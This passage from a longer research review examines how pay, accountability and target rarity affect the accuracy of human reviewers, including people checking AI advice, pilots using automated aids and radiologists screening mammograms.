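Most of these rewards came to a few dollars. *Large stakes and big mistakes* (Ariely, Gneezy and colleagues, 2009) tested whether very large rewards could make people perform worse. In 2002, 87 residents of a rural Indian town played six games of memory, dexterity or puzzle-solving. Depending on the group, a player could earn up to 4, 40 or 400 rupees per game. The average person in rural India spent 495 rupees a month.

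In the 2005 working paper, Ariely and colleagues reported that players reached the top performance level in 25.6% of games when it earned them 4 rupees, 22.2% when it earned 40 and only 6.3% when it earned 400. Players offered the highest reward also did worse at repeating a growing sequence of coloured lights, one of two games that mainly required concentration. The researchers had expected high rewards not to harm performance in either, and the evidence on the other game was less clear. Psychologists call this effect choking under pressure. A large reward may distract people, narrow their attention, or make them think consciously about movements they would otherwise perform automatically. But the experiment had only about 29 people in each group, and several of the games tested physical skills that have little to do with reading a building plan.

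Enke, Gneezy and colleagues ran a much larger experiment, using reasoning problems instead, with 1,236 university students in Nairobi (*Cognitive Biases*, 2023). Each student answered two questions of one type with no bonus, then two of another type with a bonus for a correct answer. The researchers randomly set the bonus at either 130 Kenyan shillings (about $1.30) or 13,000 (about $130), and one of the two questions counted for payment. A single correct answer could therefore earn more than the median student's monthly income of 12,000 shillings.

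Enke and colleagues studied four well-known errors of reasoning, two of which matter to reviewers. One is base-rate neglect, which means giving too little weight to how rare something is. Students read that 1% of women screened at age 40 have breast cancer, and that the test detects 80% of cancers but also gives a positive result for 9.6% of healthy women. A woman with a positive result has only a 7.8% chance of having cancer, but most people guess far higher. Reviewers face the same calculation when they judge what a warning means and real flaws are rare.

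The other error is failing to look for evidence that could expose a violation. In one version of the card problem that tests for it, students imagine enforcing the drinking age of 18 at a bar and are told they will lose their job if they fail. One customer is drinking beer, one is drinking soda, one is 16 and one is 25. The students must choose whom to check, and the correct choices are the beer drinker and the 16-year-old. In an abstract version, people choose which cards to turn over to test a friend's claim that every even-numbered card is green on the back. They commonly turn over the green card, which can't disprove the claim, and leave the brown one, which would disprove it if the other side had an even number.

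The remaining two errors were intuitive reasoning and anchoring. The test of intuitive reasoning used trick questions, such as how much a ball costs if a bat and ball cost 110 shillings together and the bat costs 100 more than the ball. (The answer is 5, but 10 comes to mind first.) In the anchoring task, students compared a quantity with an arbitrary number before estimating it. The table shows the share of correct answers on the other tasks. Its last column gives the largest improvement consistent with the data when moving from the smaller to the larger bonus (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval).

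| Task | Correct with no bonus | Correct for $1.30 | Correct for $130 | Extra time for $130 compared with $1.30 | Largest plausible improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trick questions | 34% | 38% | 48% | 35% | 18 points |
| Base rates, as percentages | 11% | 11% | 8% | 47% | 4 points |
| Base rates, as counts with a diagram | 25% | 25% | 32% | 52% | 18 points |
| Card problem, abstract | 12% | 19% | 14% | 30% | 3 points |
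| Card problem, bar | 53% | 59% | 62% | 28% | 14 points |

Across all the tasks, students spent 39% longer on a question when the bonus was $130 than when it was $1.30. Only their answers to the trick questions improved by more than chance could readily explain. Their answers to the two problems in familiar form may also have improved, but the results are too uncertain to tell. In the anchoring task, students spent 24% longer on each question but were no less influenced by the arbitrary number. Raising that number by 10 raised their estimates by about 5 at every level of pay.

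The $1.30 bonus didn't make students spend longer on the questions than no bonus did, even though it was generous by the standards of most online studies after adjusting for local prices. That comparison is less reliable than the one between the two bonuses, because the unpaid questions always came first.

Experts expected bonuses to improve performance more than they did. Enke and colleagues showed the unpaid results to 45 researchers and 23 Harvard students and offered $100 for the most accurate forecasts of the results with bonuses. On average, the forecasters predicted that performance would improve by 25% with the small bonus and by another 25% with the large one. Fifty-six percent of their forecasts fell outside the 95% confidence interval for the actual result, and nine in ten of those were too high. The forecasters correctly predicted that errors would persist even at the highest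 pay, but an employer who relied on their intuition would still overestimate how much a larger bonus would improve reviewers' reasoning.

Enke and colleagues suggest that solving most of the problems depends more on looking at them the right way than on effort. Trick questions are an exception, since anyone who stops to check the tempting answer can see that it is wrong. Among students on the same pay, those who spent an extra minute on a question were only about one percentage point more likely to get it right. If a reviewer doesn't know which document could expose a flaw, spending longer on the file may not help much.

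Unlike the players in India, the students didn't clearly do worse when offered the largest reward. They solved problems on a screen and had up to 100 minutes, which none of them used in full. A reviewer who must decide quickly under pressure may have more in common with the players.

### Rewards for finding rare targets

In visual search experiments, participants look for an object in a cluttered picture and say whether it is there. Researchers can count misses and false alarms separately, so they can tell whether a reward changes a reviewer's sensitivity or only the approval threshold. They can't tell this from reasoning problems, because the answers are only right or wrong.

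People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) note in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* that targets appear in well under 1% of cases in cancer screening and airport baggage checks. In their meta-analysis, they examine the effect as a shift in the criterion, or threshold.

Navalpakkam, Koch and Perona (2009), in *Homo economicus in visual search*, varied how often the target appeared and how much people gained by finding it or lost by missing it. As targets became rarer, participants found a smaller share of them. But participants behaved as if they were maximising their expected reward, once the researchers allowed for people not valuing rewards in proportion to their size. This suggests that an employer could offset the rarity of flaws by paying enough for each one found.

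However, people can maximise their reward without seeing any better, by saying "present" on weaker evidence. Ben did much the same when he stopped more flawed plans than Anna by refusing on slighter suspicion. A fall in misses with no rise in false alarms would be evidence of better sensitivity.

*Graded prioritisation of targets in search* also found that reward reduces the low-prevalence effect, and it describes several remedies that don't involve money. Fleck and Mitroff reduced the effect by letting people correct their previous answer, which suggests that some misses come from answering too fast. In a simulated mammogram task, Kunar and colleagues found that pairs of readers missed fewer targets than single readers did. Menneer and colleagues reduced misses by having different people search for different types of target. An organisation that wants to catch rare flaws can therefore change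 how people search as well as their pay.

### Paying people to question an AI's answer

In the experiments described so far, people worked on a task of their own. Holstein and colleagues tested pay in a setting closer to AI review, to try out the bonus for independent work that they had derived from their effort model. They asked 180 online participants, 60 on each pay scheme, to identify objects in distorted pictures. For each picture, participants saw the AI's answer and its confidence. They could accept the answer or move to a second screen and choose from 16 categories themselves. They had five minutes for 30 pictures, and the AI was right on about half.

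Every scheme offered the same maximum of £1.80, so the experiment changed what people earned money for without changing the overall stakes. The flat bonus in the table applied to every picture, and the targeted bonus only to pictures where the AI's confidence was below 50%.

| Pay scheme | Accepted the AI's answer without solving | Final answers correct | Chose to solve, then gave the AI's answer |
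|---|---|---|---|
| 6p for any correct answer | 50.5% | 64.3% | 17.3% |
| 3p for any correct answer, plus a flat 3p bonus for solving it alone | 13.0% | 63.2% | 45.4% |
| 3p for any correct answer, plus a targeted 6p bonus for solving it alone | 19.9% | 65.3% | 31.8% |

Both bonuses made people much less likely to accept the AI's answer outright, but accuracy barely changed. Holstein and colleagues report both changes in accuracy as statistically significant. Each is only about a tenth of a standard deviation, however, which an ordinary comparison between two groups of 60 would not distinguish from chance. Their result depends on giving more weight to participants whose results they judged to be more precise.

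The weighting also affects the acceptance rates, because participants who always or never accepted the AI's answer counted for more. Holstein and colleagues report separate rates for three equally large sets of pictures, which average about 48% with no bonus, 21% with the flat bonus and 33% with the targeted one. The fall is still large, but probably smaller than in the headline figures.

Much of it came from pictures on which the AI was the better judge. With no bonus, participants accepted 73.4% of the AI's answers on those pictures and only 22.1% of its answers where people usually did better, so they were already fairly selective. The flat bonus cut these rates to 29.7% and 15.4%, so it mostly discouraged people from accepting good advice. The targeted bonus did less damage, cutting them to 52.3% and 13.1%. Accuracy on the pictures where people had the advantage was also higher with the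 targeted bonus (57.3%, up from 49.9%), although that gain too would be uncertain in an ordinary comparison.

Rejecting good advice did little harm because people could still use it. They could look at the AI's answer, choose to solve the picture themselves, enter the same answer and collect the bonus, and some participants said they had done this. Other matching answers were honest, since people who solve more of the pictures that the AI got right will agree with it more often. But a manager who measured oversight by how rarely staff accepted the AI's output would have seen a large improvement under the flat bonus, even though the decisions were no better.

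Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, gave people harder material and let them question the AI. The 192 participants answered four two-choice questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an artificial language. They guessed first, then questioned GPT-3.5, a language model they knew was right most of the time, before giving a final answer. The researchers had chosen the questions so that the model's answer was right for three of the four.

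Participants' accuracy rose from 55% before the conversation to 71% after it, but they would have reached 75% by accepting the answer the model gave when asked directly. Questioning the model helped them somewhat to tell good answers from bad, as they moved further towards its answer when it was right than when it was wrong. In 40 conversations, participants got the right answer despite the model's original error, by getting it to contradict itself or piecing together information from its replies. They lost more by doubting correct answers than they gained by overcoming the model's errors.

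Telling half the participants about a possible £6 bonus had no significant effect on their accuracy or on how far they agreed with the model. This is weak evidence about stakes, because neither the bonus nor the £18.16 that everyone received depended on whether participants answered their four questions correctly. To earn the bonus, they had to question the model in a way that another copy of GPT-3.5 could imitate, and the imitation had to raise the model's accuracy on 72 new questions by at least ten percentage points. Participants had no way of knowing which style of questioning would do that. Nobody earned the bonus, although one person's conversations raised the model's accuracy from 75% to 84.9%.

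A change to the procedure had more effect than the money. Half the participants read the model's arguments for both possible answers before they asked it questions. They moved less towards the model's answer than the other half, and they were right more often when the model was wrong. But their overall accuracy was not significantly better, and there was no sign that the arguments made them more selective about when to agree. The flat bonus in the picture task likewise made people less willing to accept the machine's answer without making them clearly better at judging it.

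### Whether a month's income is enough

A critic could say that these experiments don't show what people do when a mistake would ruin them. The Nairobi students could win a month's income, but they kept their attendance fee of 450 shillings however badly they reasoned. An engineer who approves a dangerous bridge could lose their career, and people crossing it could die.

The critic is right that laboratory experiments provide little evidence about losses. Camerer and Hogarth note that university ethics committees strongly object to experiments that punish participants financially, so researchers don't know how earning money differs from losing it. It therefore remains unclear whether, as the theory suggests, blame could keep reviewers checking for rare flaws when bonuses can't.

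Laboratory studies also measure only short-run effects, as Camerer and Hogarth argue, while people in jobs can respond to incentives over months and years by taking classes, seeking advice or practising. The students in Nairobi couldn't learn probability theory in a session of about an hour, but an engineer who fears a collapse can study past failures and ask a specialist to check the calculations. Higher stakes could improve detection this way even if they do little for a reviewer already examining the plan.

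High stakes don't necessarily eliminate mistakes. Enke and colleagues cite studies of art auctions, game shows and professional golf that found systematic biases among people with a lot of money at stake. Those studies don't carefully compare large stakes with ordinary ones, so they can't show whether the larger stakes reduced the biases.

The Nairobi students also stopped working when more thought seemed worth the money. Each question had an even chance of counting, so with a bonus of 13,000 shillings, an extra minute was worth about 65 shillings on average if it raised the chance of a correct answer by one percentage point. Someone working full time at the median income would take nearly an hour to earn that. Some students may have found further thought too tiring or doubted that it would help. Many may have believed they had finished. Their average confidence was 6.2 on a scale from 0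 to 7 for both the trick questions and the card problems, and it barely changed with the size of the bonus. A reviewer who is equally sure that a plan is sound has little reason to check it again, even if a mistake would end their career.

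## Laboratory experiments that make reviewers answerable

The bonuses in Nairobi hardly changed how confident the students were in their answers, and a confident reviewer has little reason to look again. Having to explain a decision to someone may lower that confidence more than a bonus does. *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability* (Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger, 1989) mentions earlier research in which people became more overconfident when a judgment mattered more, but less overconfident when they expected to justify it. Higher stakes and accountability can therefore have opposite effects on overconfidence, so an experiment that varies only the pay can't show what accountability would do.

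In a typical accountability experiment, everyone does the same task. The only difference is that the researchers tell some participants they will have to explain their answers to another person, and tell the rest they won't. A participant who explains an answer badly faces a few awkward minutes. Scientists who sign their peer reviews risk much more, as do tennis umpires whose calls a machine can reverse in front of a crowd.

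### When having to explain a decision helps

In a 1999 review of this research, the psychologists Lerner and Tetlock concluded that accountability improves thinking only under narrow conditions. People must know before they see the evidence that they will have to answer for their decision, they must not know what their audience thinks, and the audience must care how they reached the decision rather than only how it turned out. Lerner and Tetlock (2003), in *Bridging Individual, Interpersonal, and Institutional Approaches to Judgment and Decision Making*, later proposed a framework for predicting when accountability reduces bias, has no effect or makes bias worse. Tetlock told Government Executive (2017), a magazine for American federal managers, that most forms of accountability do not improve judgment, and that those that do also require an audience people respect.

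The first two conditions rule out two easy ways to prepare for the conversation. Someone who knows the listener's opinion can agree with it, and someone who has already given an answer can spend the time finding reasons for it. Without either option, a person has to guess what objections the listener might raise, and so look for weaknesses in their own reasoning. Tetlock and his co-authors call this pre-emptive self-criticism.

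Approval jobs rarely meet these conditions. Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, points out that people in real organisations usually know their audience, such as a manager or the voters. For example, a building inspector soon learns whether the head of the department complains more about delays or about cracks.

Tetlock and colleagues tested what people do with and without the easy options. They divided 325 people into eight groups and asked for their views on affirmative action, university tuition fees, a freeze on nuclear weapons and the death penalty. Some participants believed their answers were anonymous. Others expected to justify their opinions to another participant in a recorded conversation. The researchers told some of them that this person was liberal, told others that the person was conservative, and gave the rest no description.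 Half the participants wrote down their thoughts on each issue before rating the policies on a seven-point scale, and half rated the policies first.

Two trained coders then scored the written thoughts for complexity, also from 1 to 7. A participant who mentioned only one side of an issue scored 1, one who recognised two sides without connecting them scored 3, and one who explained how to weigh them against each other scored 5. In the table, higher opinion ratings are more liberal.

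| Expected to justify opinions to | Complexity, thoughts written first | Complexity, policies rated first | Average rating, thoughts written first | Average rating, policies rated first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1.56 | 1.64 | 4.80 | 4.64 |
| Someone whose views they didn't know | 2.05 | 1.39 | 4.68 | 4.50 |
| A liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 | 5.49 | 4.71 |
| A conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 | 4.37 | 4.67 |

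As the theory predicts, people who didn't know the listener's views and hadn't yet rated the policies had the most complex thoughts, but their average score of 2.05 was well below the 3 given for recognising two sides. The experiment also had no right answers, and considering more objections would help a reviewer only if one of them revealed a real flaw.

### Agreeing, defending and refusing

Participants who knew the listener's views shifted their own towards them. Among those who wrote their thoughts first, people expecting to meet a liberal gave more liberal ratings than the anonymous group, and people expecting a conservative gave more conservative ones. *Do the Right Thing*, the study of advertising professionals, found that they were also concerned with what an audience would accept, so the habit isn't confined to students.

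This conformity disappeared among participants who rated the policies before writing anything, although Tetlock and his co-authors had expected it to be almost automatic. The researchers concluded that people needed time to imagine how the listener saw the issues, and then adopted some of that view. If they are right, a reviewer who gets more time with a file might use some of it to work out what a superior would like to hear.

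People who rated the policies before writing down their thoughts mostly defended their ratings. Among them, those who expected to justify their ratings wrote simpler thoughts than those who had rated anonymously. Taking a position had this effect only when people also expected to justify it, since the anonymous participants wrote equally complex thoughts before or after rating. All the accountable participants knew about the conversation before they rated anything, so early notice did not prevent simpler thinking once they had committed themselves. A review form that asks for a provisional verdict before the comments could similarly lead reviewers to use the comments to defend the verdict.

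The urge to defend a decision can also lead people to commit more resources to a failing policy. Tetlock and his co-authors describe an experiment by Fox and Staw in which decision-makers were most likely to do this when their jobs were insecure and they had to answer to a sceptical board. An official who approved the first stage of a troubled project, and must now decide on the second, is in much the same position.

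Simonson and Staw (1992), in *Deescalation strategies*, reported that people were less inclined to keep investing in a losing course of action when they were judged on how they made their decisions. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues (2021) tried to replicate this in two experiments. The first followed the original materials and procedure as closely as possible but did not reproduce the effects, so the second used a stronger form of accountability. A public atlas of replications lists the result as a failure. Reviewers' tendency to defend earlier approvals may therefore be harder to correct than the original study suggested.

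Accountability can also make people too cautious, particularly when their decision could hurt someone who would know whom to blame. Tetlock and Boettger (1994), in *Accountability amplifies the status quo effect when change creates victims*, asked people to judge whether a drug was acceptable for the American market. They varied the drug's benefits, the risk of side effects, whether it was already on sale, and whether participants felt accountable. Participants were especially unwilling to accept risk when they felt accountable and the drug was not yet on sale. Accountable participants were also especially likely to delay the decision or pass it to someone else when a new drug carried a moderate or high risk, even though it would save many more lives than it took.

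In this approval decision, the researchers supplied the risks and benefits, so there was no hidden flaw for accountability to help participants detect. Accountability could only change how much risk they would tolerate, and it made them refuse more readily, as Ben did in the earlier example. Accountable participants also thought about the risky new drugs in more complex ways, which counted as an improvement by the measure used in the political experiment. Yet many more people would have died if regulators had followed their advice.

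People accept harm from the status quo more easily than harm from a change they have to authorise, so it mattered whether the drug was already on sale. This tendency favours refusal in an office where every plan needs a signature. Where plans proceed unless somebody intervenes, intervening is the change, and the same fear of blame might lead an accountable reviewer to let a bad plan through.

### Answering for work done with a machine

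*Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes a simulated flight task that measures how often people trust a machine too much. Participants use a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, which takes most of their attention. They must also press the correct button whenever a gauge enters its red zone or their aircraft passes a marked point on a map. In one experiment, 80 students flew eight trials containing 100 of these events. Half had a monitoring aid that announced events and told them what to do.

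The aid made 12 errors. It failed to announce six events, and six times it recommended an action that the gauges or the map contradicted. The researchers had told students that the aid could be wrong but that the other instruments were always right. Students could catch any of the errors by glancing at the correct instrument.

On average, students with the aid missed 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without an aid missed 0.18. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong recommendations, and nearly a quarter followed all six. Blind trust in the aid doesn't explain this, because the students believed it was right about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%.

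Students with the aid still performed better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it. Removing the aid would have eliminated automation bias but made results worse.

Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for watching the instruments made more errors of both kinds. This suggests giving that responsibility back to them, but Skitka found that instructions alone did not achieve this. In a second experiment, 144 students flew a shorter version, either alone or in pairs. Some were told that they could check the aid's recommendations, and others were told that they had to. A third group was taught about the two kinds of error that people make with automation and how to avoid them.

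Students who had to check the recommendations followed an average of 3.31 of the six wrong ones, which was not significantly fewer than the 3.84 that students followed when checking was optional. Learning about the errors reduced the number to 2.59. Displaying "Verify" with each recommendation made no difference. Adding a second crew member didn't help either, which is discouraging for rules that require two reviewers. Nothing the researchers tried reduced the number of unannounced events that people missed.

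In an experiment published in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that people showed less automation bias when they had to answer for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. According to Wilkins, accountability reduced both the number of events people missed and the number of wrong recommendations they followed.

Accountability reduced both errors, which a change in threshold would not do. People who only became more willing to press buttons would miss fewer events but follow more bad recommendations, while suspicion of the aid alone would lead them to follow fewer bad recommendations but still miss the events it failed to announce. To improve on both, people had to look at the instruments. The reduction in both errors is therefore better evidence that accountability can raise sensitivity than anything in the experiments on opinions.

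It comes from a task in which people only had to look at instruments that anyone could read and that showed the correct information. Accountability helped students do something they already knew how to do but had been neglecting. A reviewer has no such instrument for catching an AI system's subtle mistake in a structural calculation. Accountability may help there no more than extra time helped the Nairobi students with probability problems.

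### Professional pilots and other tests

In *Automation bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues gave professional pilots simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. Making the pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance. One plausible reason is that airline pilots already answer to an employer and a regulator, so having to explain themselves to an experimenter adds little. Students don't already answer to anyone for how they fly. If this is the reason, experiments on students overstate what an organisation would gain by adding accountability to a job that already has several layers of it.

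Mosier and colleagues also found that pilots who felt accountable for their performance made fewer errors, whichever group they were in. The researchers did not decide which pilots would feel accountable, so this does not show that the feeling prevents errors or that airlines should try to instil it. Conscientious pilots may both feel accountable and check their instruments, without the first causing the second. Pilots who knew that they had flown well may also have been more willing to describe themselves as accountable. The researchers noticed the pattern only when they analysed the data afterwards, and such searches sometimes turn up differences by chance. They could test cause and effect only by imposing accountability, and when they did, they found no effect.

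Shah and Bliss (2017), in *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, had 52 students identify targets in a simulated combat task, where a mistake could mean firing on their own side. An automated aid was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the 60% aid made more identification errors, but this difference disappeared among students the researchers had made accountable. Accountable students may have relied less on the aid when it was poor. However, each combination of aid and accountability had only about 13 students, so a real difference could easily have gone undetected.

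Wilkins tested whether accountability works with no authority figure in the room. Forty people played a computer game in which they shared resources with an automated partner. Half expected an interview afterwards, while the other half believed nobody was collecting data. The groups differed in how much they shared and in their scores. But they did not differ significantly on the question Wilkins designed to measure accountability, which asked how prepared they felt to justify their decisions. Their behaviour may have differed for another reason, such as one half believing that the session didn't count.

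In *Check the box!* (2023), Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues studied a task closer to office work. Participants selected job applicants using a dashboard that displayed an AI system's recommendations. One group received general information about the system, a second learned that it could make errors, and a third read about their own responsibility for the decision. Participants who learned about the errors checked the recommendations more thoroughly. To the researchers' surprise, those who read about their responsibility did not.

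People who checked more thoroughly also chose more suitable applicants, but this too is a correlation, and ability may explain both. The information about errors made participants rate their own decisions more highly, but an employer should not treat those ratings as evidence of better decisions.

Wilkins distinguishes responsibility, which is an obligation, from accountability, which is being prepared to explain oneself to somebody. This may explain the disappointing result, because people can accept that a decision is theirs without expecting anyone to ask about it. The instruction to verify in the flight task had the same weakness. In both experiments, warning people about how the machine fails helped more than reminding them whose job it was to check. The warning gave them a reason to look and some idea of what to look for.

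An audience can also discourage people from using good advice. In experiments that David Almog reported in 2025, people used AI advice less when others could observe them using it, even though their performance suffered. McLaughlin and Spiess's model predicts the reverse, because it assumes people fear extra blame for overruling a machine that turns out to be right. Both can be true if people avoid whatever they think their audience will hold against them. Reviewers may then follow AI advice too often in a hospital that investigates every departure from it, and too rarely in a law firm whose partners look down on colleagues for relying on it. Either can happen without reviewers getting better at telling good advice from bad.

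### Judging the method or the result

The evidence for Lerner and Tetlock's remaining condition, that the audience should judge the process, comes largely from short laboratory experiments. Siegel-Jacobs and Yates (1996) asked participants to judge other people's attitudes. Those who had to justify their method gave probabilities that matched their accuracy better than those who were judged on results. Siegel-Jacobs and Yates compared judging people on results to shouting "get a hit" at a baseball batter, since it adds pressure without guidance on how to succeed.

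Patil and colleagues doubt that such experiments isolate the effect of process accountability. Siegel-Jacobs and Yates told the process group to expect an interview about their methods, but offered the outcome group only money for good answers. An interview, unlike a payment, suggests that the researchers value a participant's thinking, and some of the benefit might come from that show of respect. The wording could also matter, because "we ask that you explain" is a polite request, while "you will be required to explain" is a demand, closer to what an official facing a disciplinary panel hears.

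The best form of accountability also depends on the task. Patil and colleagues cite experiments by de Langhe and others in which outcome accountability harmed performance on simple tasks that people could solve by analysis, but improved it on tasks that required judging the whole. Checking the loads on a beam is a task of the first kind, while deciding whether a research proposal is coherent is more like the second.

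Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, ran a much longer test, in which 1,850 volunteers spent ten months forecasting world events, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by a certain date. They could answer up to 137 questions and revise their forecasts as often as they liked. All had the same training in forecasting methods. The researchers then randomly assigned them to one of three forms of accountability, which determined the scores they received during the tournament.

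Forecasters in the outcome group were scored only on accuracy. Those in the process group were scored on how they worked and were assured that bad luck would not count against them. Half of the process score came from activity that had correlated with accurate forecasting in earlier years, including how often people updated their forecasts and how many links they put in their explanations. The other half came from trained forecasters, who rated the explanations for usefulness and for how well they applied the training. A hybrid group received both kinds of score.

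The table gives the accuracy of each group's averaged forecasts as a Brier score, which runs from 0 for perfect foresight to 2 for complete certainty in the wrong answer. It also shows how often other forecasters changed their predictions after reading an explanation from the group.

| Form of accountability | Brier score | Explanations that changed a reader's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 0.277 | 8.2% |
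| Hybrid | 0.297 | 9.9% |
| Process | 0.330 | 10.6% |

On a yes-or-no question, the accuracy gap between the outcome and process groups is about the same as the gap between always giving the right answer a 63% chance and always giving it 59%. When individual forecasters in the two groups were compared, the difference was smaller, and on one of the two measures of accuracy it was not statistically significant. Individuals in the two groups were about equally accurate on early questions, but those in the outcome group were more accurate on later ones, a difference that an hour-long laboratory session would have missed.

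The process group followed the recommended methods more diligently but was no more accurate than the other groups, even though forecasters in all three groups who reported using those methods were more accurate. A habit that good performers share may lose much of its value once people adopt it to earn a score. The same thing could happen if an airline rewarded its pilots for displaying the sense of accountability that Mosier and colleagues observed.

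The process group's explanations were the most persuasive, but when readers changed their forecasts, they improved them by about the same amount whichever group had written the explanation. A superior who judges reviewers by their written reasons could therefore favour those who argue best over those who find the most flaws.

Chang and colleagues also compared outcome accountability with no accountability. Forecasters who answered to nobody had a much worse Brier score (0.411) than a group held accountable for outcomes (0.282). Accountability may not be the only cause, because the researchers acknowledge that the groups were not well matched. The unaccountable forecasters also had no training or feedback. Training probably doesn't explain the gap, because another outcome group did just as well without it. Feedback might, since people who never learn how their forecasts turned out can't correct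 their mistakes.

The tournament is also a limited guide to an organisation's reviewers because they get less feedback than the forecasters did. About three times a month, the forecasters learned the answer to a question, and every question had a clear answer, whereas reviewers seldom learn how their decisions turned out. Judging reviewers by results would mean relying on a few disasters, many of them partly bad luck. Fear of being blamed for one could make reviewers refuse too much, as accountable participants did in the drug experiment.

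Both the EDPS and Yin and colleagues recommend planting errors for reviewers to find. This could supply some of the missing feedback, so that an organisation could hold reviewers accountable for results without waiting for an accident. If it also planted plans it had already checked thoroughly, it could count false alarms as well as misses.

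## The same experts tested in the laboratory and at work

Students in accountability experiments have little to lose, and airline pilots in simulators don't risk a real crash. A better test would compare experts' decisions at work with the same experts' decisions about the same material when those decisions had no consequences. It would also need a reliable record of which decisions were right. Breast cancer screening comes unusually close to meeting these requirements.

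A screening radiologist examines mammograms (breast X-rays) of women who have no known cancer, and either clears each woman until her next appointment or recalls her for further tests. Clearing a woman is a kind of approval, so clearing a woman who has cancer is a miss, and recalling a healthy woman is a false alarm. The hospital keeps the images and the decision, and biopsies and later screening show who had cancer. Researchers can therefore give the radiologist the same images again months or years later, when someone who reads thousands of mammograms a year is unlikely to remember them.

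Radiologists call the share of cancers that a reader catches "sensitivity". Sensitivity rises when a reader recalls more women, so it differs from d′, which measures how well the reader tells cancers from healthy breasts.

### Opposite results from two comparisons

Gur, Bandos and colleagues (2008), in *The "laboratory" effect*, asked nine experienced radiologists to reread mammograms they had already read in the clinic, mixed with others they had not. Both groups of images contained more cancers than radiologists would see in ordinary work. The radiologists had performed significantly better and differed less from one another in the clinic. On its own, this suggests that people take more care when a patient depends on them.

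Soh, Lee and colleagues (2013), in *Screening Mammography*, found a tendency in the other direction. They studied ten expert readers from the public screening programme in New South Wales, Australia, who had a median of 19 years' experience. For each reader, they collected 200 examinations that the reader had reported in the previous five years. Five readers reread their sets twice, once in their own clinic and once in a laboratory set up like a clinic, with the women's earlier mammograms available both times. The other five reread theirs in the laboratory without the earlier mammograms.

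Soh and colleagues measured how closely the test decisions matched the original ones on a scale from 0 to 1. Agreement was 0.72 in the clinic, 0.73 in the laboratory and 0.69 in the laboratory without earlier images. When five other experts read one set twice under identical conditions, their agreement with their own earlier decisions was only 0.77. Experts' ordinary inconsistency would therefore account for most of the disagreement between work and test. But experts tended to catch more cancers in the tests than they had at work, with little change in false alarms. The increase was not statistically significant, though with five experts in each comparison the study could easily have missed a real difference.

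Soh and colleagues attribute the conflict partly to differences in the information available. The radiologists in the 2008 study had software that marked suspicious areas, but only in the clinic. In an earlier comparison by Rutter and Taplin, radiologists also did better in the clinic, where they could consult ultrasound and magnified images that the test didn't include. In both studies, the extra information could have produced the better clinical results even if the radiologists were no more careful there.

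According to *Impact of Prior Mammograms on Radiologists and Radiographers' Detection*, most studies find that access to a woman's earlier mammograms reduces false alarms without changing how many cancers radiologists find. A laboratory session without earlier mammograms may therefore make radiologists look too ready to recall healthy women.

The way Soh and colleagues chose their cases probably favoured the test. A complete set contained ten cancers that the reader had caught and ten that the reader had missed but a colleague had found, so the reader's score at work on these cases was fixed at 50%. Some of the misses were presumably lapses that the reader wouldn't repeat, so a reader who was as good in the test as at work would probably have appeared to improve. When the five other experts read one of these sets, they caught 70% of the cancers on both occasions.

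The same selection may have hidden a change in threshold. Each set also included 20 healthy women whom the reader had recalled at work, and some of those recalls were presumably lapses too. Rereading should therefore have produced fewer false alarms. It didn't, so readers may have recalled women on slighter suspicion in the test. Soh and colleagues considered whether official limits on recalls had made readers stricter at work, but doubted it because false alarms did not rise in the test. That is weak evidence, given how they chose the cases.

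The room seems to matter little, so any effect of being at work must come from something else. The readers' decisions were about as close to their original ones in the laboratory as in the clinic. *Radiologist Self-training* reports no overall difference in performance between radiologists who read standard test sets at their workplaces and those who read them at workshops, based on 562 readings by 335 Australian radiologists.

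Real consequences are one possible explanation for the differences between the test and the clinic. At work, a missed cancer could kill a patient and bring a lawsuit, while in a test it affected nobody. But neither study can isolate the effect of the stakes, because the share of cancers also changed in both comparisons, and in the 2008 study so did the information available. The smaller differences between radiologists in the clinic also have several possible explanations, including shared software and shared recall guidelines.

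### When almost every image is healthy

About seven in every 1,000 women who attend screening have breast cancer, according to figures that Soh and colleagues cite. In their test sets, up to 100 in every 1,000 cases had cancer. The difference matters because people miss more targets when targets are rare, which Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner demonstrated in 2005 and which is called the low-prevalence effect. In later experiments, making targets rarer raised the share missed from about 10% to between 30% and 40%.

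Caruso and colleagues combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people needed much stronger evidence before reporting one, but their sensitivity (d′) did not consistently change. Professionals showed this shift about as strongly as novices. The true shift may be somewhat smaller than the average, because the smallest studies tended to report the largest shifts. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, rarity influenced people more than reward did.

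In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) tested whether the effect occurs when radiologists believe the patients are real. Over nine months, they slipped 100 old examinations, 50 with cancer and 50 without, into the normal work of 14 radiologists at an American hospital. They gave the women in them fictitious names and spread the cases thinly enough that cancers still made up only about 1% of the work. The radiologists had agreed to take part, but none reported recognising a planted case. When a radiologist tried to file an abnormal report on a planted case, the system revealed that it was part of the study.

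Nine months after the last case, six of the radiologists read all 100 cases in a laboratory session of about three hours. They missed 12% of the cancers, compared with 30% in clinical work. Of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, all six radiologists found the same seven in the laboratory, and at least one found each of the other eight.

*Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) reports a similar comparison at a Swedish hospital, using 758 examinations, half of them from women diagnosed with cancer within two years. Three study radiologists read the examinations instead of the radiologists who had originally read them. In the table, d′ is calculated from the other two columns, using the same bell-curve assumption as in Anna's case.

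| Study and setting | Cancers caught | Healthy women recalled | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evans and colleagues, clinical work | 70% | 20% | 1.4 |
| Evans and colleagues, laboratory | 88% | 27% | 1.8 |
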